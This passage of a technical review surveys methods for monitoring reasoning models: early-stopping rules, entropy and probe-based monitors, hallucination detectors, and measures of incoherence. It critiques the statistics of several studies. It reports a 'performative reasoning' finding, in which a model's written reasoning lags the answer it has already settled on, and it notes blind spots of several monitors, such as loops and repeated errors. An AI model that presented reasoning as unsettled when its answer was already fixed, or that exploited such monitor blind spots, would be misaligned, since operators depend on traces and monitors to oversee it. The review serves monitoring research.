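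Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of reasoning directly. They made two 32-billion-parameter models reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems, cutting the trace at the limit or adding "Wait" if a model stopped early. The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2 per cent to 55.8 per cent at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9 per cent, a drop of less than one problem. The study's counts of changed answers don't fit these accuracy figures. Beyond 12,000 tokens it lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 right answers at that point. The study is weak evidence on how often further reasoning turns right answers into wrong ones.

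*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model is told "You have an apple and an orange", given up to five irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with reasoning off and 85 to 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy dropped to about 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 showed no such decline when asked to reason longer. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce any model's accuracy.

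Some of these results show only that length and error are correlated, and a response may be long because the model has already gone wrong. Gema and colleagues asked models for more reasoning, and also sampled five responses to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest responses to 30 per cent in its longest, but requests for more reasoning had no such effect.

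*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned the instruction to reason longer. The instruction lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points on questions written to leave real uncertainty about the answer, but did not lower it on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in three Qwen models, inconclusive in two frontier models and reversed in Phi-3.5. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that extra reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. Whether more reasoning hurts thus depends on both the model and the type of question, so a fixed limit on reasoning length will not suit every case.

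### Length as a warning sign

Length is still worth measuring, since any operator who receives the trace can count its tokens. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models on each of four tests. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the test, though the two distributions overlapped heavily. Part of the gap exists because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing ten responses to the same mathematics problem. Wrong responses were still longer, by an average of 5,541 tokens in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and 5,910 in the 7-billion version. Pipis and colleagues found that small distilled models often loop, which probably explains some of the extra length.

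In *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic and colleagues reported that trace length, used as an uncertainty signal, had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 in base models. They concluded that reasoning training makes length informative. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, where the average AUROCs on competition mathematics were similar for four models with reasoning (0.872) and four without (0.878).

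The format of the question mattered more. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice, a difference Althoubi attributes to multiple-choice responses varying less in length. In all eight models, the AUROC was also 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the four other tests than on the mathematics set used for fitting. On one task the relationship was reversed, and longer traces went with higher scores. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with its longest.

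Counts of hesitation words such as "maybe" and "wait" may just be another measure of a trace's length. They gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, once Althoubi removed the effect of length. Explicit changes of plan, such as "let me try another way", may be better evidence of wandering. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found them 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in wrong traces. It also compared traces of similar length, a control that any count of such words or phrases needs.

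### Waiting for the answer to settle

A monitor that stops a trace needs a signal it can compute while the model reasons. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Entropy After Think. After each paragraph of reasoning, software adds the end-of-reasoning marker to a copy of the trace and computes the entropy $H$ of the next token, which would be the start of the answer. It then discards the copy, and the model continues. Each check takes about as much compute as generating one extra token, whereas a full trial answer requires generating many.

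The rule looks for an entropy that has stopped changing, not for a low one. It keeps a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$, and updates them after every paragraph:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha (H-M)^2$$

With $\alpha$ at about 0.2, recent paragraphs count most. When $V$ falls below a threshold, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its answer. This rule has a built-in delay because, once the entropy is constant and the mean has caught up, $V$ shrinks by a fifth with each paragraph and so takes 21 paragraphs to fall from 0.1 to 0.001.

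On competition mathematics and AIME 2025, the method used 12 to 22 per cent fewer tokens than a rule that gives every question the same token limit, without lowering accuracy. This is a fair control because it shows what adapting to each question adds. The models included an 8-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The monitor doesn't need the model's own probabilities. A 1.5-billion-parameter model computed a usable signal for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen did so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its trace.

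*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) instead tests a method that decides only once whether to stop. The model reasons for up to 8,192 tokens, and software then averages the token entropy over this first step. If the average is below the typical value for right answers, the model stops there. Otherwise it gets up to three further steps. On AIME and GPQA, with two sizes of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model and a Qwen3-30B, this saved 25 to 50 per cent of the computation. Accuracy was mostly unchanged, though the smaller GPT-OSS lost up to two points. The exact savings are uncertain, since the study gives both 43 and 24 per cent for the same rule with Qwen3 on AIME 2024. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning training, the average entropy of right and wrong answers was almost the same (0.242 and 0.255 bits), so the method could not distinguish them.

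Other rules generate trial answers and examine them. Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers agree. Dynasor adds a check of certainty. DEER, which Yue, Du and colleagues (2025) describe in *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of such methods, asks for a trial answer at words like "wait" and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. Min and colleagues retested all three against their own method, PUMA. PUMA uses a small trained model to flag steps that add nothing to the previous one, and asks for trial answers only at those points. It stops if two trial answers agree and the model's confidence in them is high. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, averaged over five tests of mathematics and science, the results were:

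| Rule | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 0% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 90.9% | 23.2% |
| Dynasor | 3.0% | 79.7% |
| DEER | 22.4% | 81.3% |
| PUMA | 28.2% | 82.5% |

Answer Convergence reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 83.3 per cent to zero because an early guess can also be stable. Trial answers can also use more tokens than they save. With an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GPQA, DEER used over four times as many tokens as letting the model finish. PUMA's average saving over five models was 26.2 per cent, but only 4 per cent for a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA.

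These results depend heavily on settings. In the retest by Min and colleagues, Dynasor lowered Qwen3-30B-Thinking's GPQA accuracy from 72.7 to 67.7 per cent and saved 32 per cent of the tokens. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on the same test with what appears to be the same model. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 59.1 per cent, and the method saved 77 per cent of the tokens. Comparisons between stopping rules therefore mean little unless both rules have been tuned with equal care.

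### Reading the answer from activations

A probe doesn't need trial answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final choice among four options from its activations on a partial trace. Simple probes that read one token at a time performed near chance. The successful probes combined information from all the tokens so far, using learned weights.

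The study compares the probe with forced answers and with a text monitor, a Gemini model that reads the partial trace and names the answer the trace has committed to, if any. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe could predict the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer over 90 per cent probability from the start, while the text went through all four options three times. On GPQA, the probe and the monitor improved at similar rates as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning progressed.

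Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning. The monitor's instructions explain part of the gap between it and the probe, because the monitor had to withhold an answer until the text supported one, while the probe always made a prediction. But answers forced early in the reasoning were also accurate, which is better evidence that the later text contributed little.

The probe takes little compute and can signal when to stop reasoning. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80 per cent saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA, with similar accuracy. The researchers trained the probe only on MMLU, so the GPQA result shows some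 ability to generalise, though both tests offer four lettered options. Free-form answers would need a different design. The probe also predicts which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is right, so its confidence can be just as high when the model is wrong.

### Entropy points both ways

The same study found that reconsiderations and sudden realisations occurred about twice as often per step in traces where the probe's confidence was not high throughout. If they reflect real uncertainty, an unusual cluster of them might mean the model's reasoning is wandering. This is the idea behind the Reasoning Path Deviation Index of Guan and colleagues.

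Most of the entropy in a trace comes from the forks that Wang, Yu and colleagues described, such as "Wait" and "But". Average entropy therefore works as a soft count of these words, with no need for a list of them or a cut-off for each token. The index is a ratio:

$$\text{RPDI} = \frac{\text{average entropy of the last } W \text{ tokens}}{\text{average entropy of the whole trace so far}}$$

In steady reasoning, the ratio of the recent average to the trace's average so far stays near 1. The best setting was a window of 512 tokens and a threshold of 2. For example, if the trace has averaged 0.3 nats per token, the software ends the reasoning when the last 512 tokens average more than 0.6. It checks only at certain boundary tokens, to avoid cutting a step in half.

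Across eight models and seven tests of mathematics and science, accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points on average. Savings were small:

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 67.6% → 75.5% | 6,814 → 6,280 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 87.3% → 89.1% | 9,970 → 9,613 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 87.6% → 89.7% | 11,123 → 10,921 |

The gain wasn't uniform, and a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 7.5 points on GPQA. Some of the gain may also come simply from avoiding the token limit. A run that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong, so any rule that makes the model answer in time will help.

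This rule stops a model when entropy is high, while Sharma and Chopra stop it when entropy is low. Both can be right, because low entropy suggests that the model has settled on an answer and a sudden rise suggests that its reasoning has gone wrong. But Duan and colleagues found that entropy also fell towards zero once a loop began, so a rule that treats low entropy as a sign of confidence would accept a looping trace as finished. The deviation index would miss the loop too, since its ratio would fall below 1. A monitor that uses entropy therefore needs a separate check for repetition.

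Falling entropy also doesn't show that the answer is right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found a similar decline along correct and incorrect traces, so it used the shape of the whole curve to tell them apart. Thresholds don't carry over between models. On AIME 2024, Sharma and Chopra measured an average entropy of 0.447 bits for wrong answers from Qwen3-30B and 0.468 bits for right answers from GPT-OSS-120B. A cut-off between those two values would accept a typical wrong answer from Qwen3-30B and reject a typical right answer from GPT-OSS-120B.

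Even for one model, the direction of a signal can change. Althoubi measured entropy over the answer's own tokens, treating low entropy as a sign of a right answer. Within a single model, the AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the test, and a value below 0.5 means that low entropy tended to accompany wrong answers. In a formula combining six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer counted in its favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. The 32-billion-parameter version showed no such reversal. An operator therefore has to check both the signal's direction and its threshold on the model and task at hand.

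### Saved tokens and detected failures

Most of these studies report tokens saved and average accuracy, but neither shows that a monitor detected overthinking. If a model has settled on a wrong answer, stopping it saves tokens and leaves accuracy unchanged, but the user still gets the wrong answer. An unchanged average can also hide losses. If a stopping rule keeps the model from abandoning five correct answers but stops it before it reaches five others, accuracy is the same as with no rule.

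Losses of this kind will tend to fall on hard problems, where a model needs most of its trace. Zhai and colleagues measured lower redundancy on the hardest competition problems, at 46 to 85 per cent, and those figures cover only problems the models solved. A benchmark with many easy questions therefore makes early stopping look safer than it would be for a user with mostly hard ones.

To test a stopping rule as a detector, researchers would have to label each stop by whether the answer was already settled, about to get worse, or about to improve. They can do this with forced answers by letting the stopped trace continue. Caldarella and colleagues came close to this with a rule that stops after five identical trial answers in a row. The rule roughly halved the length of traces and lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent. The share of questions on which the model lost a right answer rose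 from 10.1 to 18.4 per cent. However, these figures imply that more of the shortened traces than of the full ones contained a right answer at some point. This is impossible if the shortened traces are the full traces cut short, so the increase needs confirmation.

On GPQA questions that the model could not solve, the entropy measured by Entropy After Think often never stabilised, so the stopping rule never fired and the model used its whole token budget. Wang, McInerney and colleagues left these questions out of their main GPQA results, and suggest adding a second rule that halts the model when the entropy's variance falls too slowly. These runs are a weakness of the method for saving tokens, but an operator looking for wandering could flag them as likely failures.

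## Can token probabilities and repeated sampling reveal a wrong answer?

A model can settle on a wrong answer after brief reasoning. Researchers usually study this problem as hallucination detection. Strictly, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or lacks support in the source material, though many studies count every wrong answer as one. Most detectors use either agreement between repeated answers or the token probabilities within a single answer.

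### Counting votes

Repeated sampling began as a way to improve answers. In self-consistency, software samples several reasoning traces for the same question at a temperature above zero, ignores the reasoning, and takes the most common final answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

Here $y_i$ is the final answer of trace $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is $y$ and 0 otherwise. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) compared voting over 40 samples with taking one greedy answer, and found that voting improved arithmetic accuracy in all four models tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share of samples that agree with the winning answer also serves as a confidence score,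 and a low share marks the answer as doubtful.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as an estimate of how often the model gives each answer. More samples make the vote more likely to select the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) models each question as having a fixed chance of a right answer per sample. If that chance is 40 per cent and all the wrong samples give the same answer, a vote of 15 samples is right only 21 per cent of the time, and a vote of 41 about 10 per cent. If the wrong samples are spread over many different answers, the right answer will usually win the vote with the same 40 per cent chance per sample.

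### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting votes is easy when answers are numbers or letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. They used a language model to check whether two answers implied each other, and put them in the same group if they did. They then calculated semantic entropy by applying the token entropy formula to the probabilities of the groups.

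One of their questions is what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Suppose a model gives ten answers, all worded differently. Six correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C, three name G12D, and one names a different protein. Grouping these by meaning gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. Without grouping, the entropy would be about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, even if all ten named G12C. With grouping, it would be 0 in that case.

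This example uses the discrete version of the method, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. But the grouping can be wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

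A long answer contains many claims, and a second sample may cover different ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The method targets "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that change with the random seed. They state that it doesn't help with errors a model makes systematically.

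### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy, like any measure of agreement, misses errors that a model repeats in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using trivia and science questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

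That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree. The AUROC for token probability also fell, from between 0.65 and 0.86 to between 0.46 and 0.63, so the probabilities of a single answer don't reliably detect these errors either. Probes trained on the same dataset did better, at 0.75 to 0.86. In a comparison of nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. If this continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

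A different model may not make the same error. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and trained another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly under a different prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports high certainty in 10 to 40 per cent of errors on such questions, and *HACK* (2025) reports it in 9 to 43 per cent, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

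In long answers, one fabrication can make the next harder to detect. Suppose a model is unsure where a chemist studied and picks Leeds. It may then name a Leeds professor as her supervisor with little uncertainty, because the false claim is now part of the context. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims from four Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run, and these later fabrications were almost four times as common. Token entropy rose at the first fabrication but lost half of that rise within one token. These figures compare fabrications only with each other, so they don't show how much harder it becomes to tell them from true claims.

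### How scoring changes the results

Many researchers have used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, to decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several detectors with GPT-4o mini as the grader, which agreed with human labels much better than ROUGE did. For Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens) fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the model grader. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper reports the drop for perplexity as 45.9 per cent, but that is a percentage of the new score. As a percentage of the old score, the drop is 31 per cent.

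*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains how labelling errors can favour a particular detector. Random errors only pull every AUROC towards 0.5, but errors related to answer length can favour detectors whose scores also depend on length. Some detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks with length. At 0.9 per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token answer has 0.005. ROUGE also tends to give long answers low scores, because the extra words dilute the overlap with the reference answer. ROUGE can therefore label a long, correct answer wrong, and the answer's low probability then counts as a successful detection.

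The two studies disagree about whether length is a good detector. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple length measures perform about as well as complex methods even when a model grades the answers, while Santilli and colleagues found that length measures ranked last under a model grader. Some of the disagreement comes from how they measured length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread in length across ten samples had an AUROC of 0.751, close to semantic entropy at 0.773, but both require repeated sampling. The length of a single answer had an AUROC of only 0.671. For Mistral-7B, however, the length of a single answer scored 0.693, higher than perplexity, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

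Some test sets contain text that reveals the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a program that only compared the two texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. On the two datasets of freely written responses, detectors that needed no labelled examples performed near chance. Two trained probes reached about 0.91 on one of these datasets, but no detector exceeded 0.57 on the other. Both sets of responses are older than Llama-3.3-70B, the main model tested, so its signals came from processing text that other models had written. The near-chance results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's uncertainty reveals its own errors.

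*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had four Llama and Qwen models write their own answers to 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to code. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat semantic entropy in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task type with results for both. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.63. *The Illusion of Progress* found that semantic entropy beat perplexity when its prompts contained no worked examples. *OpenHalDet* used five samples, compared with ten in *The Illusion of Progress*, and included tasks whose answers are harder to group by meaning, which may account for part of the difference.

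*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) reports that the order of four detectors nearly reversed between two 3-billion-parameter models. But the models gave only 12 and 5 correct answers to 200 questions, so the reversal may be chance. The paper's more useful result is that, on a second dataset, the AUROCs of all four detectors fell to between 0.46 and 0.59 when a faulty scoring rule labelled about 60 per cent of answers as correct.

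### Five signals along a reasoning trace

Most of these tests used short answers, but token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones less well when a problem needs several steps. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compared the cumulative distributions of token entropy in sound and hallucinated outputs. The largest gap between the two curves was more than 13 percentage points on trivia questions but 5 on GSM8K. Averaging over a whole trace may hide a signal that is stronger in one part of it.

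Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for such a part. They generated one trace per question at a temperature of 0.6 and computed five signals at each token from the sorted probabilities $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$ of the likeliest tokens. They used the top 200 tokens for open models and the top 20 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose services expose no more. The last two columns show the values for two invented sets of probabilities, with $K$ = 200:

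| Signal | Formula | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Negative log-likelihood | $-\ln p_{(1)}$ | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Nucleus size | $\min\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)} \ge 0.9\}$ | 2 | 2 |
| Near-tie share | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[p_{(i)} \ge 0.9\,p_{(1)}]$ | 0.005 | 0.010 |

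The two cases have nearly the same entropy but clearly different margins, because one has a strong favourite and the other is close to a tie.

Thoria and colleagues took the mean and the maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. For each window, they trained a simple classifier on these ten numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong, and measured its PR-AUC on questions held out from training. The comparison of interest is

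$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(\text{first } T \text{ tokens}) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{full trace})$$

If some early window beats the full trace, they call the pattern committed failure and the best window the commitment point. They interpret this to mean that the model has locked onto a wrong path by then, so later tokens only add noise. If no early window beats the full trace, they call the pattern persistent uncertainty and take it to mean that the model never settles on a path. Each label applies to a model paired with a benchmark, not to an individual trace.

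Everything after the final answer was deleted before the signals were computed, because a model may restate its answer or keep writing, and wrong responses tend to be longer. If 400 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.30 nats and the model then adds 400 tokens of confident repetition at 0.02, the average falls to 0.16 even though the reasoning is the same. The deletion removes this effect, but not differences in the length of the reasoning itself. The maximum of a signal, for instance, tends to be higher over a longer trace because it covers more tokens.

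The study covers 23 configurations on school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and coding, with 14 in the committed group and nine in the persistent group. For Gemma4-31B on coding problems, PR-AUC was 0.430 using the first 256 tokens and 0.374 using the full trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, PR-AUC was 0.76 using the first 128 tokens and 0.82 using the full trace. PR-AUC changed in the predicted direction in 20 of the 23 configurations. Across the 14 committed configurations, using only the early part of the trace raised PR-AUC by a pooled average of 0.013, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.005 to 0.020.

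### Are these two kinds of failure?

A gain of 0.013 is small, and the evidence for the two groups is weaker than these counts suggest. A configuration is labelled committed only if an early window beats the full trace, so the labelling guarantees the study's finding that all 14 committed configurations show a positive gain (p = 0.00006). The count of 20 out of 23 includes the same 14. Of the nine persistent configurations that remain, six show a positive gain, and a fair coin tossed nine times would land heads at least six times about a quarter of the time.

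Choosing the best of several windows also exaggerates the gain. Even if early windows were no better than the full trace, one of them would often score higher by chance. To avoid this, researchers could choose the window using half the questions and measure the gain on the other half.

The study doesn't apply its labels consistently either. It labels Qwen3.5-2B on GSM8K as committed, with a gain of 0.005 (interval −0.036 to 0.045). It labels Qwen3.5-9B on the science questions as persistent, although the first 400 tokens beat the full trace by 0.029 (interval −0.093 to 0.156). Neither gain is distinguishable from zero. Three of the 14 committed configurations come from splitting Gemma4-31B's results on competition mathematics by difficulty. Thoria and colleagues argue that the combined results average over different kinds of failure, but no early window beats the full trace in those results.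 Without the split, the direction held in 17 of 20 configurations and the pooled gain was 0.012.

They also excluded configurations with failure rates outside 15 to 60 per cent and an AUROC below 0.55. One was Qwen3.5-9B on competition mathematics, which failed 14.6 per cent of the time and had an AUROC of 0.43. They had a statistical reason, because a PR-AUC based on few failures is unstable, but the results therefore provide little evidence about models that rarely fail, the ones an operator is most likely to deploy. They had separately excluded two configurations because too few failures remained after the deletion step, and restoring those didn't change the pooled gain.

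Even a large early advantage wouldn't prove that a model had committed to an answer. Forcing an answer at the supposed commitment point, as in the studies of overthinking, would test this directly. If the model already gave its final wrong answer there and rarely changed it later, "commitment" would be an accurate term.

### One trace or fifteen

The distinction also implies that a committed model should repeat its error across samples, so agreement between them should be a poor guide, while a persistently uncertain model should give varied answers. Thoria and colleagues compared agreement between samples with signals from a single trace on 198 graduate-level science questions, using 15 samples from each of three models. Agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the single-trace signals. A random detector would score about 0.22 for Gemma4-31B, which got 43 questions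 wrong, so the single-trace signals do carry some information.

Adding the extra signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma4-31B, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B. All three intervals include zero. The theory predicts the largest gain for Gemma, the only committed configuration here, but its gain was the smallest. With so few failures, this order may be due to chance, and it doesn't support choosing a detector based on the supposed kind of failure.

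The main advantage of single-trace signals is therefore that they need less computation. When the service exposes token probabilities, computing statistics from them takes almost no extra work. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured about 2 milliseconds per prompt for a classifier of this kind. Fifteen reasoning traces take about fifteen times the computation of one, even if a server produces them in parallel to shorten the wait. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the meanings of the answers. If all ten answers agree, the software makes 18 checks, comparing nine of them with the first in both directions. It needs more checks if they differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41 per cent fewer samples on average for the same performance.

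One way to reduce sampling is to use a single trace to decide which questions need a vote. Thoria and colleagues ranked questions by single-trace confidence and skipped the other samples for the most confident ones. For Gemma4-31B, skipping 30 per cent of questions missed none of the 20 that counted as self-consistency failures and would cut the average from 15 samples per question to 10.8. For Qwen3.5-9B, skipping 20 per cent missed none of 24 failures, and skipping 30 per cent missed two. Finding no misses among 20 failures is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent.

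These savings depend on deleting the text after the answer. When the signals covered the full output, skipping 20 per cent of Gemma's questions missed seven of the 20 failures. Operators therefore need software that reliably finds where the answer ends, even in responses that don't follow the requested format.

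## How is loss of coherence defined and measured?

Researchers use "loss of coherence" to describe three failures. A model can give different answers to the same question, which is a warning that any one of them may be wrong. It can contradict itself, for example by rating both a claim and its opposite as likely. It can also begin a conversation well and get worse as the conversation continues. These failures can occur separately, so each needs its own measure. For example, a model can contradict itself in exactly the same way in every run. Consistency between runs also doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

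### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between attempts. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually apply this to a model that they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran it repeatedly. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, summed over all the questions in a test:

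$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

At 0, the model makes the same errors every time. Close to 1, nearly all of its error comes from differences between runs.

The calculation is simplest with the Brier score, which treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one per option, and adds up the squared differences from the correct list. Suppose a question has four options and A is right, so the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always picks B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 1 + 1 = 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0.

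Now suppose the model picks A half the time and each of the other options a sixth of the time. Its average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), so its squared bias is 1/4 + 3 × 1/36 = 1/3. A wrong pick has an error of 2 and a right one has an error of 0, so the average error is 1. The variance is the remaining 2/3, and the error-incoherence is also 2/3.

Error-incoherence depends on how often a model is right as well as on how consistent its mistakes are. A model that picks the correct answer, A, nine times out of ten and B the tenth time always makes the same mistake. But its squared bias is only 0.02 out of a total error of 0.2, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

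The number is easier to interpret for coding tasks. SWE-bench gives a model real software bugs to fix and runs a set of small automatic tests on the result. For a single test, the formula reduces to the share of runs that pass it. For a whole task, it gives the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another, so it measures how often a retry would help.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included GPQA, MMLU, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the variance on those tests therefore reflects sensitivity to the prompt, and an operator who resends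 an identical request would not see that part. The main multiple-choice results use an error score based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the Brier score showed the same patterns.

### Longer attempts vary more

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length on every task and for every frontier model. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. To control for difficulty, they split each question's attempts at their median length, measured in tokens for GPQA and actions for SWE-bench. On both benchmarks, the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

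By contrast, giving models larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long attempts may therefore result from unstable answers rather than cause them. Gema and colleagues saw the same contrast in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on distracting questions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that long attempts may vary more, whether or not a model wrote them, because a long argument can justify more of the answer options than a short one. The experiments don't rule this out. The objection matters for general claims about how models fail, but less for an operator, who can use the correlation without knowing its cause.

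Averaging several answers reduces the variance. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per question from o4-mini and averaged up to 32 at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, while the bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 2/3 to 1/12 and the error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.2. Averaging is little help to an agent that takes irreversible actions, because it can't try again.

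### Larger models and harder questions

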